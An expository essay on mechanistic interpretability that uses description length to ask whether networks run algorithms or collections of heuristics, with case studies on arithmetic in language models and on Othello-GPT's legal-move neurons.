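Early in training, when the modular-addition network answers 30% of the pairs correctly, its function differs from the task function. The task function has a one-line description, so it passes the test. If the network's answers to the other 8,938 pairs are fixed but follow no pattern, each takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so any description of the network's function needs roughly 61,000 bits for these answers alone. That is 70% of the length of the full table, so the network's function fails on any reasonable threshold. A researcher who described the task function would credit the network with an algorithm that it hadn't yet learned. Once the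 network answers every pair correctly, the two functions are the same, and so is the test result.

Judging a network's function by its task can also make the function seem more complex than it is. A telephone directory has no description much shorter than itself, but a network that answers every name with the same number computes a very simple function.

Ablation scores based on performance have a similar weakness, because they compare a circuit with the task rather than with the network. Suppose a network and a circuit inside it each answer 80% of questions correctly but never miss the same question. The circuit's sufficiency, its accuracy divided by the network's, is 1, although the two disagree on 40% of the questions. Méloux and colleagues instead use the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs, which is 0.4 here.

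## Addition in language models: a set of heuristics is also shorter than the table

Nikankin and colleagues claim that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm, based on their study of four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four had learned from general text, without extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt was a bare calculation such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Every answer fit in a single token, so the model had to produce it all at once.

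The researchers searched for the mechanism using only calculations that the model got right. Both Llama models answered 97% of the additions correctly, but Pythia-6.9B answered 30% and GPT-J 23%, so the explanation leaves out most additions for these two models.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

To find the circuit, they used activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt. Suppose the prompt is "226 − 68 =" and the replacement comes from "21 + 17 =". If the patch lowers the probability of 158 or raises that of 38, the component matters.

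A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition in Llama3-8B. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the residual stream only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and calculated

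faithfulness = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none).

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer, and N_none is N with every component ablated. Faithfulness in Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 across the four operations and was 0.97 for addition.

This figure does not measure accuracy. N is 1 when the correct answer has the highest score, and lower when another answer does. If the model gets a prompt right, N_model is 1, so with N_none at 0.5 and N_circuit at 0.98, faithfulness is 0.96 even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

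In the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Across 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation mattered only for that operation, so Nikankin and colleagues treated the four operations as separate circuits.

Plots of each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt show many recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

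Most of the heuristics fall into three types, which depend on either a number in the prompt or the result. A range heuristic applies when that number lies in a certain interval. A modulo heuristic applies when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a fixed number, and a pattern heuristic applies when its digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Two rarer types cover prompts with two equal numbers and small sets of results in division.

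For a heuristic that should apply to k prompts, a program found the k prompts on which a neuron had the strongest effect, and gave the neuron that heuristic's label if at least 60% of the prompts were the same. The program gave 91% of the 3,200 neurons at least one label, though a neuron can miss up to 40% of the prompts its label covers.

### Ablations, mistakes and training

In one experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the label applied, and by less on other prompts. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other heuristics that support the same answer.

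The other experiment started from a single prompt and switched off neurons whose labels matched it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not match.

The labels therefore identify neurons that matter for a particular calculation. But a network that adds digit by digit could give similar results. It might have neurons for sums that end in 8, and switching them off would mainly cause errors on those sums.

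Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but that these neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly lower. The model seems to fail because its heuristics add too little to the correct answer's score, not because it lacks a heuristic for the case.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation for such failures, which is that attention is imprecise when a task involves many similar tokens. Its formula for the error rate also fits some tasks in which the prompt spells out the algorithm, so mistakes alone are weak evidence that a model lacks an algorithm.

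Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final heuristics accumulated gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, neurons that would keep their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. At every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, and no sudden change of method like the one in the small network for modular addition.

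Nikankin and colleagues compare how language models add with a single cohesive method, such as the column addition that children learn. They never define an algorithm by its length.

### The length of 3,200 heuristics

Nobody has to accept one particular figure for the length of this account, because it depends on what a description of a neuron must contain. Assume first that labels are enough. Nikankin and colleagues list the parameters they allowed, such as ranges of 10, 30, 50 or 100 numbers and remainders for eleven divisors. With the digit templates, this makes about 5,100 possible labels for sums up to 1,000, and 13 bits pick out one of them. Allow two labels per neuron and 14 bits for the strength of its effect, which makes 40 bits. The set then takes

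3,200 × 40 = 128,000 bits.

The heuristics are 2.6% of the size of the 5-million-bit table for sums up to 1,000. The researchers only used numbers from 0 to 300, which need a smaller table. With 90,601 pairs and 601 possible sums, that table takes about 836,000 bits, and the heuristics are 15% of its size.

Now assume that the description must also give each neuron's effect on every possible answer. At 4 bits for each of 1,001 answers, the cost is

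3,200 × 1,001 × 4 ≈ 12.8 million bits,

more than twice the length of the table. On this count the network fails the test even though it doesn't store its sums one by one.

The true description length is probably between these figures. A neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 has a regular effect, which a few numbers can summarise. The 288 neurons without a label have no known pattern that would shorten their description. Storing their effects in full and using labels for the other neurons takes about 1.27 million bits, a quarter of the table's size. This total omits the conditions under which the 288 neurons become active.

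Another weakness of the labels is that many refer to the result of the addition. To apply the rule "if the result is between 150 and 180" to 92 + 71, one has to add the numbers first. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3 models that handle the same calculation whether it appears in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem, and sorted these neurons into families of heuristics. For additions in symbols, 1,813 of the 2,304 family labels they assigned in Llama-3-8B (79%) refer to the result.

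A list of rules about the result is short only in a language that already has addition, such as Python, where one line can add the two numbers. A full account would have to explain how each neuron detects a property of the result from the two numbers. This is easy for a rule such as "the result is at least 150", because a neuron can add its inputs and apply a threshold. It is harder for "the result ends in 8", because no single threshold separates 8, 18 and 28 from the numbers between them.

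### Comparing the heuristics with a procedure

If labels are enough, both the heuristics and the one-line program are much shorter than the table. As with the 54 rules for comparing numbers, being shorter than the table distinguishes both from a list of stored answers, but not from each other. Telling heuristics from an algorithm also requires a comparison with the shortest known procedure for the task.

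A procedure that adds digit by digit is a fairer standard than Python's built-in adder. Storing the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 pairs of digits takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. If we allow 1,000 bits for this table and the instructions for carrying, the heuristics, at 40 bits each, are together 128 times as long as the procedure, and the input-output table is 39 times as long as the heuristics.

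| Account of addition for sums up to 1,000 | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| One line of Python | 256 |
| Digit table with carrying, assumed length | 1,000 |
| 3,200 heuristics at 40 bits each | 128,000 |
| The same, with the effects of 288 unlabelled neurons stored in full | 1.27 million |
| Input-output table | 5.0 million |
| 3,200 heuristics with every effect stored in full | 12.8 million |

The comparison has to use a description of how the network computes its outputs, rather than of which output it gives for each input. It also needs a known procedure for the task, which we have for addition but not for a task such as judging whether a joke is funny.

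The 128,000 bits are only an upper bound. If the same neurons follow a pattern that this description misses, a shorter description could come close in length to the procedure and reverse the conclusion. Several studies have proposed such patterns.

### Trigonometric accounts

Before the study of heuristics appeared, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) proposed that models represent numbers by Fourier features, sine and cosine waves that repeat at fixed intervals. Nikankin and colleagues accept the finding but regard it as part of a more complex mechanism, and they note that it came from models with extra training on arithmetic.

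In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) then examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right. The numbers were smaller than in the earlier study, and the prompt included more instructions.

They found that nine functions of a number *a* describe the model's internal representation of it well. One is *a* itself, and the others are the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair traces a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. The circles and the straight line for *a* together form a helix.

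To add 37 and 48, the hand with period 10 moves seven tenths of a turn and then eight tenths. It ends five tenths past a full turn, which gives the units digit 5. The hand with period 100 ends at 85 hundredths of a turn, and the straight line distinguishes 85 from 185. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method that Nanda and colleagues found in the small network for modular addition.

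To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activations for the first number with values calculated from the nine functions. These raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. They also found that attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

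They could not isolate the step where the model combines two helices into one. They suppose it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. This step does the adding, so without it the account lacks the part that would make it an algorithm. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The helix could still shorten the list of heuristics. A neuron that is active when the sum leaves remainder 3 after division by 5 can be one that responds to a single position of the clock hand with period 5. A researcher who describes the hand can state its period once and then give a position for each neuron, rather than labeling each remainder separately, as they would when looking at neurons one at a time.

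In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons of this sort in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow in the plane where the hand for its period turns. For 18 + 4, the arrows from the period-10 group add up to one that points to 2. Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Switching off the rest of the neurons in that layer's MLP instead left accuracy at 86%.

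The model uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and later converts the sum to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of the residual stream from month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. One description of the adder therefore covers all four tasks, whereas separate heuristics would require a list for each.

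At 40 bits each, 28 neurons take 1,120 bits to describe, close to the assumed length of the digit procedure. But the experiment left the rest of the model in place, including the layers that prepare the two numbers and those that turn the sum into an answer. It therefore shows that one step has a short description, though the whole computation may still need a long one.

### Addition by digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue instead that models have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even when a number is a single token. In one example, they run the model on 347 + 231 (578) and replace the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model then answers 573.

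In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups were large, and on average about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of them.

These sums involved no carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues imported a units digit that required a carry, the model mostly changed that digit and left the tens digit unchanged. Something outside the digit groups must handle carrying, so a complete description would have to include it.

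Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of this digit-wise process. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 detects a hundreds digit of 9, and a neuron for even results responds to the units digit. They looked at the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each digit position in each of ten layers and found that the type of heuristic usually matched the position. If this held for all 3,200 neurons, three tables of digit sums and a rule for carrying, perhaps 2,000 bits in all, could replace most of the labels.

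The evidence for this is preliminary, as they acknowledge, and at least one known heuristic doesn't fit. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for multiples of 13 in the multiplication circuit, and those multiples can't be identified from a single decimal digit or from any of the clock hands.

The trigonometric and heuristic findings conflict less than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests by presenting them as opposing views. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum fits all three accounts, because it can be labeled with a pattern, follows a wave with period 10, and detects a units digit. The accounts differ on whether such neurons belong to a common scheme.

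The answer may also vary between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studied models trained from scratch on addition. When the sum was a single token, as in the studies of heuristics and helices, more than one strategy worked, and the representations the models learned depended randomly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### A program made from the heuristics

A direct way to test the list of heuristics would be to run it without the network. A program would take two numbers, check which of the labels apply, add up the corresponding effects and print the answer with the highest score. Comparing its answers with the network's on every pair would show how much of the behaviour the list reproduces, and the length of the program would replace the guess of 40 bits per neuron. (Its wrong answers would add to the cost.)

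No published study seems to have done this. Nikankin and colleagues ablated some neurons and left the others with their real activations. Naganna and colleagues also tested whether their shared neurons were sufficient, but they kept those neurons' real activations, all the attention heads and the earlier layers.

Their results suggest that building the program would be awkward. Moving the shared neurons' activations from a format where the model succeeded to one where it failed corrected more than 97% of failed additions, so the same neurons seem to handle all three formats. But only 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same family labels in all three. A program built from the labels for symbols might need a different list for word problems.

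Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest to testing a written-out account of how a language model adds. They selected 4,587 neurons in GPT-J and fitted a formula to each one's input, using waves in a, b and a + b. When they ran the model with the values from these formulas and ablated all other neurons, it kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The model still had to turn those values into an answer.

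The formulas are also long, with 27 adjustable numbers each, for 123,849 in total. The input-output table for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries with 199 possible answers, or about 76,000 bits. Even at one bit per number, the formulas would be longer than the table. The clock method can be described briefly, but the only version anyone has tested neuron by neuron has a long description.

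## Othello: a long list of rules that a short program can generate

Nobody has yet found a pattern that shortens the whole list of heuristics language models use for addition. A candidate pattern is easy to write down for Othello-GPT, the network in the other 2024 study, because every legal move in Othello follows from one rule. Whether the network's neurons also follow that rule is an open question.

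Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the new disc goes on an empty square and traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal run of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and a game has at most 60 moves.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters and 8 layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 2,048 MLP neurons. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal play to predict the next move. Its only input is the list of moves so far, and it was never given the board or the rules.

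The network still keeps track of the board. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, can classify each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player to move) or "theirs". According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80.8% of squares right, while a probe on the activations gets 98.6%. The network must therefore compute most of the flips.

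### From moves to a board, and from the board to legal moves

The researchers studied the two halves of the task separately. For the first half, they looked at an early move in one game. After layer 0, the probe could not determine who held square C4, but after layer 1 it correctly classified the square as "theirs". The case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, attributes 20–25% of this change to a rule that depends on a single neuron in layer 1. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

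The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 often flips its neighbours in that line, but the move may flip discs in another direction instead. In 7 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 stayed "mine" even though the neuron was active, and later layers corrected the error. The rule applies only to this line. This rule was the researchers' first evidence for the many local rules they proposed, though they could not rule out that the model also uses a single succinct algorithm.

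The second half of the task is more orderly. Call an empty square, a run of opposing discs next to it, and a disc of the player's own colour at the far end a pattern. The study counted 1,036 patterns and treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. To score the detectors, it used

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the neuron's detections that are correct and R is the share of the real cases that it detects. On 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on the neurons, the coverage was 90.6%.

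These detectors differ from heuristics like the A4 rule because a single pattern is enough to make its move legal. Yet no single detector has much effect on the output. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average. Ablating them in layer 7 raised it by 15%, so the neurons there seem to make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspect that this evens out the scores, because random play makes all legal moves equally likely.

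In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions come from a set of 320 about the state of each square, the last move and the discs that it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they fixed the neurons at their average activation instead.

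They then tested individual patterns. For each playable square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, ablated the neurons whose trees respond to one of them, and used the other as a control. Outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% for the control pattern. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees identify the right neurons. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of cases, and Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

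Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found a possible reason. In one experiment, the last MLP received only the outputs of layer 0 and the last attention layer, without the direct contribution of the layers between. The network's top prediction was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, up from 0.007%. The top prediction therefore almost always remains legal when the pattern neurons at the current move lose their direct route to the output.

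### A loop that prints the patterns

The 1,036 patterns look like a lot to learn, but they all come from the same geometry. Suppose there are d squares beyond an empty square in some direction. The player's own disc can then be at any distance from 2 to d, which gives d − 1 patterns (or none if d is 0). Going right along a row, the eight squares have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 squares beyond them, so the row contributes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 patterns. Eight rows and two directions make 336, and the columns add another 336. Diagonals vary in length, and each of the four diagonal directions contributes

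21 + 2 × (15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1) = 91,

or 364 together. The total is 336 + 336 + 364 = 1,036.

A five-line program in Python prints them all:

```
for s in range(64):
 for a in(-1,0,1):
  for b in(-1,0,1):
   for n in range(2,8):
    if(a or b)and 0<=s//8+a*n<8 and 0<=s%8+b*n<8:print(s,a,b,n)
```

A program of 146 characters, or 1,168 bits, can generate the list. Each line of its output gives a square, a direction and the distance to the player's own disc. Writing out one pattern directly takes 12 bits (6 for the square, 3 for the direction and 3 for the distance), so all 1,036 patterns take 12,432 bits. The program is less than a tenth as long as the list, and the gap would widen on a bigger board.

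Both are tiny compared with the input-output table. Each of the four centre squares can be in two states and each of the other 60 in three, which gives 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 7 × 10²⁹, arrangements of the board. Many can never arise in play, but the table would still be far too large to store. The list of patterns therefore passes the test by a huge margin even without the program that generates it, as the 54 rules for comparing numbers did.

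The count of 1,036 includes some patterns that never occur. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the four centre squares can never be empty. Each accounts for 19 patterns, so 76 are impossible and 960 remain. If the study's percentages refer to all 1,036, they understate the network's coverage, because the best detectors covered about 779 patterns, or 81% of those that can occur, and the looser threshold raises this to 98%.

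### The parallel-circuit objection

A reader of the 2024 study argued in a comment that an algorithm running in parallel looks like a mass of local rules. A typical program for finding legal moves consists of a few nested loops. A processor running it performs a long series of local checks, and someone without the source code could recognize the algorithm only from the order of those checks. Parallel hardware, such as a transformer, can perform all the checks at once. There is then no order to observe, and an observer may see only unrelated computations.

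The reader's example was an adder from Vollmer's *Introduction to Circuit Complexity*, a textbook on what circuits of logic gates can compute. In column addition, each step has to wait for the carry from the one before. The fast adder avoids the wait. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the binary digits of the two numbers at position i, counting from 0 on the right. The lecture notes *Addition Limits* define

Gᵢ = AᵢBᵢ and Pᵢ = Aᵢ ⊕ Bᵢ.

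Gᵢ is 1 if both digits are 1, in which case the position generates a carry. Pᵢ is 1 if exactly one of them is, in which case the position passes on any carry it receives. With + for "or" and adjacent letters for "and", the carries into the next three positions are

C₁ = G₀

C₂ = G₁ + P₁G₀

C₃ = G₂ + P₂G₁ + P₂P₁G₀.

In binary, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101. Position 0 generates a carry and positions 1 and 2 pass it on, so P₂P₁G₀ is 1 and a carry reaches position 3. The other digits of the sum are 0, so the answer is 1000, or 8. Each carry formula uses only the input digits, not earlier carries. If gates can take any number of inputs, the circuit therefore has the same depth (the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence) however long the numbers are.

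The drawback is a longer list of checks. Adding two ten-digit binary numbers takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 of them. A researcher who found these checks one by one inside a network would record 55 rules such as "both numbers have a 1 at position 0, and exactly one has a 1 at each of positions 1 and 2". Each rule would matter for only some inputs, and none would look like carrying. Yet one sentence generates them all: for every position and every position to its right, check whether the right-hand position generates a carry and every position in between passes it on.

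Circuit theorists needed a way to say when such circuits amount to an algorithm, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one size. Adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. If those circuits need not resemble each other, a family can solve problems that no program can. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but a family of circuits can if the circuit for size n has the right answer for the nth program built in. Each circuit is trivial, but nobody could construct the whole family. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be uniform, which means that a single program must be able to print the circuit for any given size, and this gives the whole family a finite description.

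The reader suggested applying the same idea to Othello-GPT. If a short program can generate its heuristics, they may be a crisp algorithm after all. Uniformity alone can't settle this, because Othello-GPT is one network for one size of board, and a program can print any single circuit by storing it whole. For one network, the relevant measure is how short the generator is compared with the list it prints.

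### Whether the neurons follow the loop

The objection shows that the local checks alone don't rule out an algorithm, but it doesn't show that Othello-GPT has one. The five-line program describes the rules of Othello. It describes the network only to the extent that the neurons follow the same pattern, and any departures from that pattern have to be added to the description.

The neurons in layer 0 follow a pattern closely. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, another note from the 2024 study, reports that each of the 60 playable squares seems to have exactly one neuron that is active if and only if a player has moved there. One sentence describes all 60 neurons. Their positions in the layer are arbitrary (neuron 1442 detects a move to B3, and neuron 1198 a move to B5), but the description can ignore their order.

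The record of the board also has some shared structure. Probes for 64 squares with three states each use 192 directions in the network's activations, which take 98,304 numbers to specify. Lee and colleagues replaced them with one set of vectors for squares, another for the three states, and a rule for combining the two. This kept 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the numbers. In the new description, neighbouring squares on the board tend to have similar vectors. The saving of about two fifths is modest compared with the loop, which saves nine tenths of the list of patterns. Lee and colleagues also do not claim that the network itself uses this form.

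The pattern detectors look less regular. A neuron usually responds to a group of patterns for one square, and the loop does not determine the groups. If the groups follow no rule, describing each of the 610 best detectors takes 6 bits for its square and up to 18 more to mark which of the square's patterns belong to the group. The total could reach 14,640 bits, more than the full list of patterns. The decision trees are even longer. A tree with 15 questions and 16 predictions takes about 250 bits, so the 913 trees for layer 5 could need 230,000 bits, roughly 200 times the length of the generator. The other 1,135 neurons in that layer have no good tree.

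Both figures would shrink if the groups or the trees repeated from square to square. Some evidence suggests that they don't repeat everywhere. Singh and colleagues got weaker results for the 12 squares around the centre, where the same neurons may serve several squares. The 2024 study also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. These may help because a corner, for example, is never legal in the first few moves. The rules of Othello do not use the move number, so no program based on the rules alone would print these neurons.

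Maar came closest to testing the generator directly. Each of his rules for flipping discs specifies a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. These are the legal-move patterns seen from the other end, so the same loop generates them. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was clearly higher when the rule applied. Most rules had few or no neurons, but some had a great many. For each move, he then kept the neurons for the rules that applied and set all the others to their average. The network's record of flips was no more accurate than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons remained.

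Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. It is equally evidence against the generator, which depends on those neurons existing. But he tested only one kind of rule, used a loose criterion for assigning neurons, and says his code may have a bug.

He also found a mechanism in the attention layers that is closer to a general procedure than the separate rules are. Attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier points in the game, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A reconstruction of this mechanism matched the real attention output on 81.8% of occupied squares. The mechanism is approximate, and different heads handle different regions of the board, but it can be outlined in one sentence.

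The network's mistakes also add to the description length. Its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 positions, but it also assigns some probability to other illegal squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total share of probability on illegal squares grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A program that applied the rules would keep that share at zero throughout the game.

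### Eight layers and sixty moves

A person would track the board by replaying the game, updating the position after each move. Most people have this short procedure in mind when they ask whether Othello-GPT runs an algorithm, but another commenter on the 2024 study explained why an 8-layer transformer can't use it. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours before the move, which depend on all the earlier flips. At any point in the list of moves, a layer can read only what lower layers have computed there and at earlier points. If layer 5 completes the board after move 30, the calculation for move 31 can use that board only from layer 6 onwards. Each update therefore finishes at least one layer later than the one before, so the network runs out of layers after a few moves, while a full game needs up to 60 updates.

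The commenter concluded that the network has to work with partial results, which here seem to be guesses that are probably true. Maar's probes are consistent with this. In every layer, the record of the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse.

The argument rules out replaying the game move by move, but not every short method. Carrying in addition also seems to need one sequential step per digit, yet the fast adder needs fewer. Nobody in the discussion could offer a comparable shortcut for Othello, and one of the study's researchers thought the network's heuristics might be close to the best its architecture allows. If so, saying that the network doesn't run an algorithm because it doesn't replay the game would hold it to a standard that no transformer of its depth could meet.

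The architecture also explains part of the list's length. A transformer has no loop over the squares of a board, so it needs separate machinery for each square even if the check is always the same. A network that followed the five-line program perfectly would still have to detect all 960 possible patterns. The evidence for an algorithm therefore depends on whether the rules for different squares are copies of each other, not on how many rules researchers find. Rotating or reflecting the board turns any legal-move pattern into another one, which sorts the 60 playable squares into nine types. To check for copies, one could rotate the decision trees for one corner and see how well they predict the neurons for the other three.

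## How the measure depends on the description language, on search and on running time

If the decision trees for one corner of the board also fitted the other three, a researcher could replace four lists of rules with one list and an instruction to rotate it. The number of bits saved depends on how briefly the description language can express a rotation. All the program lengths so far are for Python, at 8 bits per character, and another language would give different lengths.

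### The invariance theorem and small tasks

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Grünwald and Vitányi state it for any two universal languages A and B:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C.

K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that print the object x in languages A and B. They differ by at most C, which depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that runs programs written in B. This interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is a program in A that prints x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same kind of limit in the other direction. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) illustrates C with the length of a Python interpreter written in C++.

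A fixed constant eventually stops mattering as strings get longer. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and consider it not very meaningful to assign a particular complexity to a particular string. But the table of a small task is a particular string. The table for addition up to 1,000 has 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. If the interpreter takes a megabyte, the constant C is 8 million bits. The theorem then allows the shortest description to be tiny in one language and as long as the table in the other. Zenil (2020) makes the related point in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* that nothing guarantees quick convergence.

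C is a worst case, and ordinary languages may differ by much less. The 32-character addition program relies on Python's plus sign. Without it, this program does the same job:

```
a=int(input());b=int(input())
while b:a,b=a^b,(a&b)<<1
print(a)
```

Here a^b adds the binary digits without carrying, and (a&b)<<1 holds the carries, moved one place to the left. The loop repeats until no carries are left. The program has 63 characters, or 504 bits. This is 248 bits more than the original but still only about one ten-thousandth of the table, so addition has a short description even without the plus sign.

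Finer comparisons are less robust. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B take 1,120 bits to describe, and the digit-by-digit procedure is assumed to take 1,000. The 120-bit gap is half of what the plus sign saves, so it is too small to show which description is shorter. For Othello, the list of legal-move patterns is 11,264 bits longer than the program that prints it. The list would be shorter only in a strange language that makes loops very awkward to write. The invariance theorem rules out such a language only if the interpreter has fewer than 1,408 characters.

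Enlarging the task would help, because the table grows while both addition programs stay the same length, so the gap between table and program eventually exceeds any constant. But Othello-GPT plays on only one size of board, so a researcher describing that network can't enlarge its task.

### Why a failed search proves little

Even in a fixed language, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. This second program would contain the complexity calculator, a few more lines and 20 bits for the number one million. If that comes to 100,000 bits, then a 100,000-bit program has printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the calculator is longer, the target can be raised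 until it exceeds the program's length, because each doubling of the target adds only about one bit to the program.

A search can find shorter and shorter programs that print the table, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest. That would require checking that no shorter program prints the table. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that will eventually print it.

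A proof can't rule out a shorter description either. Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible. Otherwise a short program could search for a proof that some very long string is incompressible and then print that string, so the string would have a short description after all. A program that checks proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics would almost certainly need far fewer than 5 million bits. So nobody will be able to prove that a particular table of that size has no shorter description, although most such tables have none that is much shorter.

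Practical compressors avoid these difficulties by searching for only a few kinds of pattern. Zenil explains that the popular ones detect repetition and miss other regularities. The first 2,400 digits of π contain no useful repetition, so such a compressor uses about 8,000 bits to encode them, even though a short program can print any number of digits of π.

Finding a short description that matches a network's steps therefore settles whether the network runs an algorithm, but failing to find one doesn't. Before Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric method in the modular-addition network, someone could have gone through its neurons one by one and recorded a long list of rules, with no way of knowing that a shorter description existed. The conclusion that a language model adds with a bag of heuristics could likewise be revised if someone finds a shorter description.

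A failed search for a short description can still rule out a whole family of descriptions, provided that researchers name the family in advance and test every description in it. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the definition is useful even when nobody can compute its value, because it turns vague intuitions about patterns into statements that people can prove. Similarly, the claim that a network has no short description has a definite meaning, even if nobody can confirm it.

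### The smallest circuit

A less powerful description language makes exhaustive search possible in principle. A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and has no loops, so it always finishes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a small circuit as a compressed input-output table from which a reader can recover any single entry. The smallest such circuit can be found by trying every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, until one reproduces the table.

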